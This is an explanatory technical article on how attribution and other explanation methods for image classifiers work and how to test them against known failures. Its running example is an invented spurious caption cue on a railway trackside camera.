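# Checking Explanations of Image Classifiers Against Known Failures in Safety-Critical Monitoring

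## Image classifiers in safety monitoring and what a known failure is

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a score for each of a fixed set of categories. Almost all image classifiers today are neural networks, which compute the scores through long chains of simple arithmetic. A training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the scores match the labels on thousands of example images. Nobody writes a rule for what a fallen tree looks like, and the network comes to rely on whatever image features reproduce the labels. The finished weights are millions of numbers, with no list of those features.

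Railways have begun using such programs to monitor their tracks. *Konkan Railway Deploys AI System To Detect Landslides, Boulder Falls* (Parab, 2026) describes a pilot system at an Indian tunnel and its deep cuttings that is sensitive enough to send an alert for a small boulder or a crossing buffalo. Near Coimbatore, in southern India, a thermal camera system for detecting elephants produced more than 7,100 alerts in two and a half years, and drivers slowed or stopped on more than 3,280 occasions, according to *AI surveillance helps prevent elephant deaths on Coimbatore railway stretch* (IANS, 2026). Those alerts go to forest staff and station masters, and drivers get their instructions by radio, so the program does not brake trains directly.

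For the most critical functions, railway safety standards tolerate less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), who work for the train maker Alstom, point out in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that developers of image models typically aim for 80–99% accuracy. At 99%, a classifier processing one image per second would make 36 errors an hour. They write that the industry therefore keeps AI out of safety-critical functions such as detecting obstacles on the rails. They name explainability as one of three things that would have to improve before that changes, so it matters whether the explanations are any good.

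### From a score to an alarm

A track monitor might have two categories, "clear" and "obstructed", and give each image a score *s* between 0 and 1 for "obstructed". The operator picks a threshold *t*, and the system raises an alarm whenever *s* ≥ *t*. A missed detection occurs when a rock lies on the track but *s* is below *t*, and a false alarm occurs when the track is clear but *s* reaches *t*. Lowering *t* reduces missed detections but increases false alarms.

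A classifier's confidence score is usually not a true probability, even though it looks like one. Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, ran two public detectors over the same 4,306 images, using the most confident detection in each image as that image's score. At a threshold of 0.5, one detector missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke and the other missed 8.4%. Sandireddy then used labelled images to set thresholds for a chosen miss rate. Holding misses to 5% produced false alarms on 1.2–3.0% of the harmless images, depending on the detector and the scoring rule; holding them to 1% produced false alarms on 6.7–21.9%. Some fires scored 0.00, so adjusting the threshold could not recover them. The worst false alarms included foggy woodland, mountain clouds and a bedroom lamp with a warm glow. For railway cameras, *Obstacle Detection at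 Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) notes that a system relying on a single camera can mistake a shadow for an obstacle.

Designers often add further filters after the threshold. The system in *Smart Railway Obstruction Detection System using IoT and Computer Vision* (2026) has one threshold of 0.50 for the classifier's confidence and a second of 0.60 for the final alert. *Interpretable Human Activity Recognition for Subtle Robbery Detection in Surveillance Videos* (2026) describes a filter that raises the alarm only if the classifier fires in a minimum number of frames within a sliding window. This filter works well against flicker but does nothing against an error with a steady cause, because the cause is present in every frame of the window.

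### The caption on camera 7

The following invented example is used throughout. A railway has twenty trackside cameras. Camera 7, an older type, prints the site name and time as a caption in the lower left corner of every image. It overlooks a cutting where rocks often fall. Bouketta, Niar and Ouarnoughi (2026) stress in their survey, *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems*, that dangerous faults are rare on railways, which leaves developers with badly unbalanced data. In the example, the developers therefore collect pictures of obstructions wherever they can, mostly from camera 7. In the finished training set, 80% of the obstructed images have the caption, compared with only 10% of the clear ones.

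Rocks and branches vary in shape, but the caption always looks the same, so the network learns to respond to the caption. The classifier does very well on test images from the same archive because the caption appears with obstructions there too. In service, it raises false alarms at camera 7 and misses rocks at the other nineteen cameras, whose images have no caption in the corner.

The caption is a spurious cue, an image feature that goes with the label in the training data but has no real connection to what the system should detect. Camera monitoring has many possible spurious cues. *Explainable AI for Biodiversity Monitoring and Ecological Image Analysis* (Bent, Houliston and colleagues, 2026) reports that animal detectors have mistaken ice patches, shadows and boat wakes for animals, and that such mistakes do not always show up in overall accuracy figures.

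### Faithful, plausible, useful

An engineer who suspects such a problem may ask for an explanation of the network's output. Because the network is already trained, this will be a post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure computes after the output. For images, it is usually an attribution, which gives each pixel a score for its part in one output. A heatmap shows these scores as colours over the image. The scores depend partly on the assumptions of the procedure that computes them. The next section explains how the main methods calculate them.

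An explanation can be good in several senses that people often confuse. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two of them for language models, and the same terms are now used for images. Faithfulness is how far the explanation reflects what the output depends on. Plausibility is how far it matches what a person expects the model to use. A third sense is usefulness to a person. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) measures it by having one group study a model's predictions with explanations and another group study them without, then asking both to guess the model's output on new images. If the group with explanations guesses right 75% of the time and the other group 60%, the explanation has a usefulness of 75/60, or 1.25.

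If camera 7 photographs a real rock but the classifier raises the alarm because of the caption, a heatmap that highlights the rock is plausible but unfaithful. An inspector who trusts the heatmap will approve a classifier that will miss the next rock at camera 12. Jacovi and Goldberg think this combination may be the worst case when someone acts on the explanation. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) warn in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* that developers can cause it by accident when they train a model to produce heatmaps that match human markings, because the model may still rely on its shortcut.

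A heatmap that highlights the caption is faithful but implausible. An inspector who expects it to highlight a rock may dismiss it as a glitch in the explanation software. *CAuSE* (2025), which presents a method for explaining classifiers in sentences, has a comparable example. The human reference answer mentioned black clouds, but the more faithful explanation mentioned that the picture was black and white, which matched the reference less well but was a better clue to a fault.

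Faithfulness does not guarantee usefulness either. Colin and colleagues give the extreme case of an "explanation" that consists of all the model's parameters, which is complete but unusable. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg invented a heatmap over text that marks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust the punctuation maps and make better decisions, although the marks have nothing to do with how the model works. The railway equivalent would be software that highlights the rails when an alarm is correct and the sky when it is false. This would help a dispatcher decide which alarms to trust, but the engineer looking for the caption would learn nothing from it, so any claim that an explanation is useful must specify the task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) calls it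 a common mistake to test an explanation's faithfulness and report the result as usefulness.

*Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) argues that any evaluation should check faithfulness first, because developers can do so without involving users and everything else depends on it. That seems right. But the paper also treats methods with a closed formula, such as those built on gradients, as faithful by design, which is too generous for the sense of "faithful" used here. A correct formula guarantees only that the software computed the quantity in the formula. Testing is still needed to find out whether an engineer can tell from that quantity that the alarm depends on the caption.

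### Known failures

Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful to the model by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Asking experts whether a heatmap looks right therefore measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

One way around this problem is to use a known failure, which is a wrong or wrongly reached prediction whose cause somebody has established without the explanation under test. "Wrongly reached" covers cases like camera 7, where the alarm over the real rock was correct. To establish the cause there, the engineer could paste the caption onto 200 images of clear track from the other cameras and paint it out of 200 images from camera 7. If the scores rise sharply in the first set and fall sharply in the second, the caption drives the output. The engineer can then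 check the heatmap against this result, which was obtained without it.

Failures of this kind come from two sources. Some are planted by researchers. For example, Dembinsky and colleagues put pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and tied the label to a coloured square in the corner, the type of background or a tint over the whole image. A model may not learn a planted cue, so careful studies check whether it did. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier on images of birds that all appeared against sky and dogs that all appeared against bamboo forest, then tested it on the backgrounds alone. It sorted 97% of them into the class that had appeared with that background in training.

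Documented failures arise on their own in real classifiers, and someone later traces the cause. Camera 7 is a hypothetical example. These failures resemble what an operator will meet, but there are few of them and their causes are harder to establish. If investigators found the cause by looking at a heatmap, the case cannot count as independent evidence that heatmaps find causes.

Adebayo and colleagues sort failures by where the fault lies in the two steps of ordinary machine learning. The first step, training, chooses the parameters θ that make the loss *L*(*X*, *Y*; θ) small, where *X* is the training images, *Y* is their labels, and the loss measures how far the outputs are from the labels. The second step, prediction, computes the output *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*) for a new image *x*. The fault can lie in the training data (*X* or *Y*), the parameters θ, or the new image *x*.

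| Where the fault lies | What has happened | Example from track monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Contaminated training data (*X*, *Y*) | The parameters fit a false regularity or wrong labels | The caption on camera 7; wet leaves labelled as debris |
| Damaged model parameters (θ) | The parameters in service differ from those that training produced | A software update loads half the weights file and leaves the last layers at random values |
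| Unsuitable test inputs (*x*) | The model is intact but the image is of a kind it never met in training | A replacement camera swaps the red and blue channels; the first snow falls |

The distinction matters because one explanation method may reveal the first kind of fault and miss the second. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme may not neatly fit faults with several causes. Such faults can arise easily. If the railway replaced camera 7 with a modern camera that prints no caption, misses would begin at that site too, because the change in inputs would expose a fault already present in the training data.

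### Why failures alone are not enough

A negative control is a model or image in which the suspected cause is known to play no part. It measures how often an explanation method wrongly identifies that cause. For example, a heatmap method might highlight the caption in nine out of ten classifiers that depend on it. This result alone doesn't show that the method can detect dependence on the caption, because it might highlight the caption just as often in classifiers that don't use it.

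Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, ran what amounts to the camera 7 experiment with controls. They laid a translucent watermark over 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures in one training set, over half of each in a second, and over none in a third. Models trained on the first set relied on the watermark. Their AUROC (1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 once the watermark no longer went with dogs. Yet five attribution methods gave the watermarked area roughly twice the attribution of the average pixel whichever set the model was trained on, so without the controls all five would have looked successful. Between the first two sets, whether the watermark had been informative in training accounted for only 2–3% of the variation in the attribution it received. Models that relied on the watermark gave it slightly higher attribution on average,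 but this signal was very weak.

A hypothetical validation can quantify the damage. The railway trains 80 classifiers, and tests with pasted and erased captions confirm that 40 use the caption and 40 do not. A heatmap flags a classifier when the caption's pixels receive at least 1.5 times the average attribution over a fixed set of images.

| | Uses the caption | Does not use it |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap flags the caption | 36 | 28 |
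| Heatmap does not flag it | 4 | 12 |
| Total | 40 | 40 |

Sensitivity is the share of real faults that the test flags, or 36/40 = 0.90. Specificity is the share of sound cases that it leaves unflagged, or 12/40 = 0.30. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases that it flags, or 28/40 = 0.70. These rates describe how well the heatmap test detects faults in classifiers, not how well a classifier identifies rocks. Dividing sensitivity by the false-alarm rate gives the likelihood ratio of a flag, 0.90/0.70 ≈ 1.29. A flag multiplies the odds that the fault is real by this ratio.

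If an engineer initially gives a new classifier a 10% chance of using the caption, the odds are 1 to 9. A flag multiplies those odds by 1.29, raising them to 1 to 7, or a probability of 12.5%. The same result follows from counts. Of 1,000 such classifiers, 100 use the caption and the heatmap flags 90 of them. It also flags 630 of the 900 that don't, so 90 of the 720 flagged classifiers, or 12.5%, use the caption. The ratio of 1.29 is uncertain because there were only 40 models in each group. Its 95% interval is about 1.02 to 1.61, and even the upper end would raise the probability to only about 15%. Raising it from 10% to 50% would require a ratio of 9. At the same sensitivity, the heatmap would have to flag only 4 of the 40 classifiers that don't use the caption, instead of 28.

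This heatmap is more informative when it does not highlight the caption. It leaves 280 of the same 1,000 classifiers unflagged, and 10 of these use the caption, so a clean result lowers the probability that a classifier uses the caption from 10% to 3.6%.

All these figures depend on which sound classifiers the railway picks as controls. In the experiment by Clark and colleagues, models trained without watermarks gave the watermark even more attribution than models that relied on it. The railway could therefore get a different false-alarm rate if its 40 controls were all trained without captions than if their training images had included the caption equally often on clear and obstructed track.

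## How the explanation methods work

Explanation methods for image classifiers compute different quantities, so two correct programs can draw different heatmaps for the same alarm. One program may measure how much the score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter, while another measures how far the score falls when a grey square covers that pixel. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many such disagreements to choices that users rarely see, especially the choice of what to compare the image with.

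A very small classifier makes the differences visible. Suppose the network at camera 7 had learned to recognise rocks as well as the caption, so that either is enough for an alarm. Let *d* = 1 mean that an obstruction is present and *t* = 1 that the caption is present (*t* no longer stands for the alarm threshold). The score is

*f*(*d*, *t*) = min(1, 2*d* + 2*t*).

Values between 0 and 1 represent a half-hidden rock or a faded caption. The baseline, or reference input for the comparison, is (0, 0), which represents clear track without a caption and scores 0. The two features count equally, and the score reaches its maximum of 1 once *d* + *t* reaches 0.5. An image with both a rock and a caption, (1, 1), is far past that point. An image of clear track with a caption, (0, 1), also scores 1, which is a false alarm.

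### Input gradient and SmoothGrad

The input gradient of pixel *i* is the derivative ∂*f*/∂*x<sub>i</sub>*, which measures how fast the score would change if that pixel became very slightly brighter. One backward pass, which applies the chain rule from the output back to the image, computes the derivatives for all pixels.

At (1, 1) the score is saturated, meaning it has reached its maximum and small changes to the inputs don't affect it, so the gradient assigns 0 to both the obstruction and the caption. It also assigns 0 to both at (0, 1), although the caption alone caused that alarm.

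Gradient maps of real photographs also look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, moved one image by an amount too small for a person to see and found that the derivatives for a single pixel swung widely along the way, though the network classified every image on the path correctly. Their remedy was to average the gradients of *n* noisy copies:

SmoothGrad<sub>*i*</sub> = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>*k*</sub> ∂*f*(*x* + ε<sub>*k*</sub>)/∂*x<sub>i</sub>*,

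where each ε<sub>*k*</sub> is random noise with standard deviation σ. They got the clearest maps with σ at 10–20% of the range from darkest to brightest pixel, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. They judged clarity by eye, on 200 images, so their comparison is evidence of plausibility and not of faithfulness.

Averaging does not fix the problem in the small example. With 15% noise, *d* + *t* would have to drop seven standard deviations from its value at (1, 1) before the score changed. From (0, 1), just under 1% of the noisy copies fall on the slope, where both derivatives equal 2. SmoothGrad therefore gives about 0.018 to both the caption and an obstruction that isn't in the picture. The software is working correctly, because a derivative describes how the score would change if a feature changed, whether or not that feature contributed to this alarm.

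### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, got around saturation by collecting gradients on the whole way from the baseline *x′* to the image *x*:

IG<sub>*i*</sub> = (*x<sub>i</sub>* − *x′<sub>i</sub>*) × ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> ∂*f*(*x′* + α(*x* − *x′*))/∂*x<sub>i</sub>* dα.

In practice, the software blends the baseline and the image in 20 to 300 steps, computes the gradient at each blend, averages the gradients, and multiplies each pixel's average by the difference between the pixel's value and its baseline value. The attributions add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*), a property known as completeness, so Integrated Gradients divides the rise from the baseline score to the image score among the pixels.

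For the image (1, 1), the blends are (α, α) and the score is 4α until it reaches the ceiling at α = 0.25. Both derivatives are 2 up to that point and 0 afterwards, so each feature gets 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. For (0, 1), the blends are (0, α). The caption's derivative is 2 until α = 0.5, so the caption gets 2 × 0.5 = 1. The obstruction gets 0 because it doesn't differ from the baseline.

These attributions can change with the baseline. If the engineer picks the baseline (0, 1), a clear track with the caption, then the image (1, 1) scores no higher than the baseline and both features get 0. Expected gradients, an alternative method, averages over many baselines drawn from the training images. If half of those baselines contain the caption and none contain an obstruction, each feature gets 0.25.

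Sundararajan and colleagues suggested a black image as the natural baseline for object recognition. With that baseline, the formula multiplies every black pixel by zero, so a caption in black lettering would never appear on the map, even if the network depended on it strongly. Sarpong and Commey call the all-zero baseline "almost always wrong" for images and prefer a blurred or average picture. But blurring a picture from camera 7 leaves a smear in the corner where the caption was, so the baseline already contains part of the cue.

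A better baseline for testing this suspicion would be the same photograph with the caption painted out. Only the caption's pixels would differ, so by completeness their attributions would add up to the drop in score between the two images. The engineer could measure that drop directly, without Integrated Gradients.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

A neural network passes numbers through successive layers of units. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and hands it back layer by layer, each unit dividing what it received among the units that fed it. The basic rule is

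*R<sub>i</sub>* = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> (*z<sub>ij</sub>* / Σ<sub>*i′*</sub> *z<sub>i′j</sub>*) *R<sub>j</sub>*, with *z<sub>ij</sub>* = *x<sub>i</sub>w<sub>ij</sub>*,

where *R* is the relevance of a unit, *x<sub>i</sub>* the value that unit *i* sends forward and *w<sub>ij</sub>* the weight on its connection to unit *j*. A common variant adds a small constant ε to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and another gives extra weight to positive contributions. Users often apply different rules to different layers.

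The result describes how the score flowed through one particular set of weights. Sundararajan and colleagues object that two networks can give identical outputs for every input and still receive different LRP maps. For example, a programmer can build the small classifier in two ways that compute the same alarm function. The first uses one hidden unit, as 1 − ReLU(1 − 2*d* − 2*t*), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. At (1, 1) the hidden unit is 0, the whole score comes from the constant 1, and LRP with the ε constant gives both features 0. The second uses two hidden units, as ReLU(2*d* + 2*t*) − ReLU(2*d* + 2*t* − 1). At (1, 1) these units have the values 4 and 3, and receive relevances of 4 and −3. Each unit splits its relevance evenly between the features, so each feature gets 2 − 1.5 = 0.5.

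### Grad-CAM

Convolutional networks slide small pattern detectors over the image. Each detector produces a feature map, a coarse grid recording where its pattern occurs. Grad-CAM works on the feature maps *A<sup>k</sup>* of one chosen layer, usually the last convolutional one:

*α<sub>k</sub>* = (1/*Z*) Σ<sub>*i,j*</sub> ∂*f*/∂*A<sup>k</sup><sub>ij</sub>*, and map<sub>*ij*</sub> = ReLU(Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *α<sub>k</sub>* *A<sup>k</sup><sub>ij</sub>*).

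Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all positions of a feature map to get one weight for that map. It then adds up the weighted maps, discards negative values, and stretches the resulting grid to the size of the photograph. The heatmap shows which coarse regions contain patterns that raise the chosen class's score. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis* (Dagnaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains that Grad-CAM can be added to a wide range of trained networks, while its predecessor, CAM, required a particular type of final layer and often retraining.

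Averaging the gradients can erase information. Suppose a feature map responds equally to a rock and to the caption, with a gradient of +1 at the rock and −1 at the caption. The average is 0, so the feature map drops out of the heatmap. HiResCAM, a later variant, multiplies the gradient and feature map position by position before adding, so the gradient of +1 at the rock still counts. Both methods produce a blank heatmap when the gradient is zero everywhere, as it is for the small classifier at (1, 1) and (0, 1).

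The choice of layer limits how fine the map can be. A common network reduces a photograph 224 pixels wide to a final grid of 7 × 7 cells, each 32 pixels wide, so a caption 10 pixels high shares its cell with the ballast around it. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, used one network whose last layer had only 2 × 2 cells for a 64-pixel image, so the map could single out only a quadrant of the image. Earlier layers have finer grids, but their patterns are simpler and less closely tied to any class.

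### Occlusion and RISE

Occlusion needs no access to the network's interior. The software covers one patch *p*, runs the classifier again, and records the drop:

occlusion<sub>*p*</sub> = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with *p* replaced).

Occlusion covers one patch of the image, measures how far the score drops, then moves the patch and repeats. This is close to what an engineer would do by hand. At (0, 1), where the image has a caption but no obstruction, it gives the right answer. Covering the caption lowers the score from 1 to 0, so the caption gets 1 and the obstruction gets 0. At (1, 1), where both are present, it gives 0 to both, because either one alone keeps the score at 1.

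RISE covers many places at once. It generates random masks, runs the classifier on each masked image, and gives each pixel the average score over the masks that left it visible:

RISE<sub>*i*</sub> = (1/*Np*) Σ<sub>*n*</sub> *f*(*x* ⊙ *m<sup>n</sup>*) *m<sub>i</sub><sup>n</sup>*,

where *m<sub>i</sub><sup>n</sup>* is 1 if mask *n* leaves pixel *i* visible, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, *N* is the number of masks and *p* the probability that a pixel stays visible. Jia and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image.

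Some masks hide the rock and the caption together, so RISE can detect what occlusion misses. With *p* = 0.5, the rock and the caption each get 1 at (1, 1), and an irrelevant patch of sky gets 0.75. At (0, 1), the caption gets 1, while the sky and the empty place where a rock might have been get 0.5. An irrelevant pixel gets the average score over all masks rather than 0, and only the differences between pixels are informative.

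Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) use masking for another purpose in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*. Their tool, ReX, looks for a small set of pixels that is enough to keep the classification when all the other pixels are set to a neutral value. On their test images, these sets averaged 3–5% of the picture. At (1, 1) in the example there are two such sets, the rock alone and the caption alone. A program that reports only one set could show the engineer the rock and leave out the caption.

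### LIME and Shapley values

LIME replaces the classifier, in the neighbourhood of one image, with a simple sum. The software divides the image into segments of similar colour or texture (superpixels), switches random combinations of them off, and records the scores. It then fits

*g*(*z*) = φ<sub>0</sub> + Σ<sub>*j*</sub> φ<sub>*j*</sub>*z<sub>j</sub>*,

where *z<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if segment *j* is visible, by minimising the squared error Σ<sub>*z*</sub> π(*z*)(*f*(*x<sub>z</sub>*) − *g*(*z*))². Here *x<sub>z</sub>* is the masked image, and the weight π(*z*) is larger for masked images that resemble the original. The fitted φ<sub>*j*</sub> are the attributions.

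The example has four combinations, with scores 0, 1, 1 and 1. If π weights all four equally, LIME gives each feature 0.5. If π gives almost no weight to the image with both features hidden, the other three all score 1 and LIME gives each feature almost 0. LIME's result can therefore shift between that of Integrated Gradients and that of occlusion, depending on how π defines "nearby". Chockler and colleagues add that LIME never refines its segments, so if the segmentation puts the caption and dark ballast in one segment, the explanation will also group them.

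Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a joint payoff among players. The players here are pixels or segments. The software reveals them one at a time in some order and credits each with the change in score at the moment it appears. The Shapley value is the average over all *n*! orders:

φ<sub>*i*</sub> = (1/*n*!) Σ<sub>orders</sub> [*v*(those before *i*, plus *i*) − *v*(those before *i*)],

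where *v*(*S*) is the score when only the features in *S* are present. At (1, 1), whichever feature comes first gets the full 1 and the other gets 0, so each averages 0.5. At (0, 1) the caption gets 1 in both orders.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires a score for each of the 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations of *n* features, which is generally impractical beyond about 20 features. KernelSHAP estimates the values from a sample of masks. It uses LIME's regression, with weights chosen so that fitting it to all the masks would give the exact Shapley values.

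Shapley values and Integrated Gradients agree on all the images so far, but they can differ. If the caption is half faded, making the image (1, 0.5), Integrated Gradients gives 0.67 to the rock and 0.33 to the caption, while Shapley values still give 0.5 to each. Sundararajan and colleagues, who discuss a similar case, concede that preferring one answer over the other is "somewhat subjective".

Shapley values also require a decision about what "absent" means. An absent feature can be replaced with its baseline value or averaged over the values that usually occur with the features that are present. Averaging keeps the inputs realistic but lets correlations between features affect the Shapley values. For example, suppose a classifier uses only the caption, *f* = *t*, and the railway's training set has equal numbers of obstructed and clear images, with captions on 80% of the obstructed ones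 and 10% of the clear ones. When both the caption and the obstruction are present, (1, 1), using the baseline gives the caption 1 and the obstruction 0. Averaging gives the caption 0.375 and the obstruction 0.175, because captions are more common on obstructed images. An engineer could easily mistake that 0.175 for evidence that the classifier uses the obstruction.

### Attention rollout

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, each token takes in information from the others in proportions that the network computes for each image. These proportions form the attention matrix. A special class token collects information through the layers, and the network computes its scores from that token after the last layer.

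Attention rollout follows the proportions through all the layers. For layer *l* it averages the matrices of the parallel attention heads into *Ā<sup>l</sup>* and mixes in the identity matrix *I*, since each token also carries its own content forward:

*Â<sup>l</sup>* = 0.5*Ā<sup>l</sup>* + 0.5*I*, and *R<sup>l</sup>* = *Â<sup>l</sup>* *R*<sup>*l*−1</sup>, with *R*<sup>0</sup> = *I*.

The class token's row of the last *R* is the heatmap. Suppose that in each of two layers the class token draws 60% from the caption patch, 20% from the rock patch and 20% from itself, while the patches draw only on themselves. After mixing, the class token's shares in each layer are 0.3 from the caption, 0.1 from the rock and 0.6 from itself. After the second layer, the caption's total share is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.48 and the rock's is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.16.

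Rollout estimates where the class token's information came from without using a class score, so the map is the same whether the engineer wants to explain "obstructed" or "clear". Even if the final step used no information from the caption, rollout would still give the caption 0.48. Other methods for transformers combine relevance propagation with gradients to produce a separate map for each class.

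### The test image decides what a method can show

The following table gives the attributions for the small classifier on all four kinds of image, with the obstruction's value first and the caption's second.

| Image | Score | Gradient | Occlusion | Integrated Gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, no caption (0, 0) | 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Rock, no caption (1, 0) | 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
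| Clear, caption (0, 1) | 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Rock and caption (1, 1) | 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The classifier depends on the caption in the same way in every row. At camera 7, occlusion finds the caption in every false alarm but not in pictures of real rocks, so a railway that tested it only on real rocks would conclude that occlusion cannot find the caption. The gradient responds only on clear track without a caption, and nobody would have a reason to explain that image because it raised no alarm.

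The row for a rock without a caption matters most in practice, because it describes a correct alarm at the other nineteen cameras. All four methods give the caption 0 in that row. An inspector could review hundreds of such heatmaps and see the rock highlighted in every one, without learning whether the model also responds to the caption. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a broad class of methods, a zero attribution does not in general mean the model is insensitive to the feature. A test set for a suspected cue has to include images where the cue is present and the real target is absent.

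### Which score, and which sign

The ceiling causes some of the zeros in the table, and an engineer can avoid them by explaining the score before the ceiling is applied. For 2*d* + 2*t*, the gradient is 2 for both features on every image, and at (1, 1) occlusion also gives 2 to each. Real classifiers offer a similar choice because they compute an unbounded number for each class, the logit, before converting the logits into probabilities that flatten near 0 and 1. Jia and colleagues computed their Grad-CAM maps from the logit. But the operator's alarm depends on the final score. Removing the caption from (1, 1) lowers the unbounded number from 4 to 2 and leaves the alarm on, so a map of the logit can reveal a dependence that made no difference to this decision. The logit is therefore more useful for finding hidden cues, while the final score is better for working out why an alarm went off.

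Most methods explain one class at a time, so the choice of class matters too. When the classifier misses a rock, the map for "clear" may be more useful than the map for "obstructed". To see what separated two candidate classes, Smilkov and colleagues computed a map for each, scaled both to the range 0 to 1, and subtracted one from the other.

Attributions can be negative, and software often takes their absolute values before displaying them as colours. Smilkov and colleagues found that this gave clearer pictures for photographs of everyday objects. They suggest this is because brightening a pixel may raise the score for a ball if the ball is white on a dark background, and lower it if the ball is dark on a bright one. However, taking absolute values makes evidence for an obstruction look the same as evidence against it. Signed values can cancel when they are added up over a region. The pixels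 of a letter and those of the gaps around it may have opposite signs, so that the total for a caption the network depends on is close to zero. The same network can therefore pass or fail under the railway's cut-off of 1.5 times the average attribution, depending on whether the software takes absolute values.

Some programs multiply the gradient by the pixel's value, which makes maps look sharper. Smilkov and colleagues warn that the sharpness may come from edges in the photograph, and that black pixels can't show up on the map if the software stores black as 0. Smilkov and colleagues also cap the brightest values at about the 99th percentile, because a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black.

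### Explanations that are not heatmaps

An engineer cannot tell from a heatmap that marks the lower left corner whether the network reacts to the lettering, its brightness or the patch of ballast behind it. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, describes this as the difference between where a model looks and what it sees, and uses concepts to explain what it sees.

The best-known concept method is TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018. The engineer collects pictures that show the suspected concept, here captions, and a set of random pictures. The software runs both sets through the network, records the activations (the numbers that a chosen layer passes on), and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The direction *v* at right angles to the dividing boundary, pointing towards the captions, is the concept activation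 vector. For each image *x* of the class under study, the software then computes

*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*a*(*x*)) · *v*,

where *a*(*x*) are the image's activations and *h* is the rest of the network, from that layer to the class score. The TCAV score is the share of images with *S*(*x*) > 0. It answers a question about a whole class: for how many pictures of obstructions would a little more "caption" inside the network raise the score?

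TCAV requires somebody to suspect the caption first. It also has the same weakness as gradients. If a layer represented *d* and *t* directly, the TCAV score over all alarm images would be 0 for the capped score and 1 for the uncapped one. Random pictures can also produce a direction, so users repeat the procedure with random sets in place of the captions and compare the scores, which is a form of negative control. Fel's own method, CRAFT, extracts concepts automatically by finding recurring patterns that can be combined to reconstruct the activations. It then estimates how important each concept is. Fel shows that this last step implicitly uses attribution methods, so the choices described above apply here too.

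A different approach looks for the training images behind a decision. Influence functions estimate how the output would change if one training image had counted for more, or had been missing. They are expensive for large networks, and Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, mainly use a cheaper measure:

*S*(train, test) = cos(∇<sub>θ</sub>*L*(test), ∇<sub>θ</sub>*L*(train)),

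where ∇<sub>θ</sub>*L* is the direction in which the network's parameters would have to move to increase the loss on that image. If the two directions agree, learning from the training image also reduces the loss on the test image. For a false alarm over captioned clear track with its true label "clear", the captioned pictures of rocks should get strongly negative values, since learning from them made the error worse. If the engineer uses the label that the network predicted, the same pictures come out as strongly helpful.

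The ranking alone might not show whether the caption matters, because all those pictures also show the same cutting. Bacha and George therefore take the gradient of *S* with respect to the training image's pixels, which produces a heatmap on that image. In one demonstration, the training photograph contained a person and a dog. The map marked the person when the test image showed a person, and the dog when the test image showed a dog. At camera 7, such a map could help distinguish the influence of the caption from that of the rock face behind it.

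Counterfactual images show what would have had to be different in an image *x* to change the decision. The software searches for the closest image *x̃* that gets a different decision, for instance by minimising ‖*x̃* − *x*‖ subject to *f*(*x̃*) < 0.5. For the false alarm (0, 1), the counterfactual is the same scene with the caption faded to just under 0.25. For (1, 1), both the rock and the caption have to fade to just under 0.125, so the engineer can see in the image the joint dependence that occlusion missed.

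For real photographs, the closest such image often differs from the original only by faint noise that means nothing to a person. Developers therefore add a generative model, which restricts the search to realistic pictures or fills in the parts that a mask removed. But if this model was trained on the same railway archive, where captions and obstructions appear together, it may remove the rock whenever it removes the caption. The engineer then can't tell which change ended the alarm.

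### Which methods suit current networks

For convolutional networks, Sarpong and Commey list Grad-CAM and HiResCAM for coarse maps, Integrated Gradients and expected gradients for pixel-level maps, and RISE for when the network's internals are inaccessible. For transformers, they list attention rollout and relevance propagation, but they mainly discuss text models.

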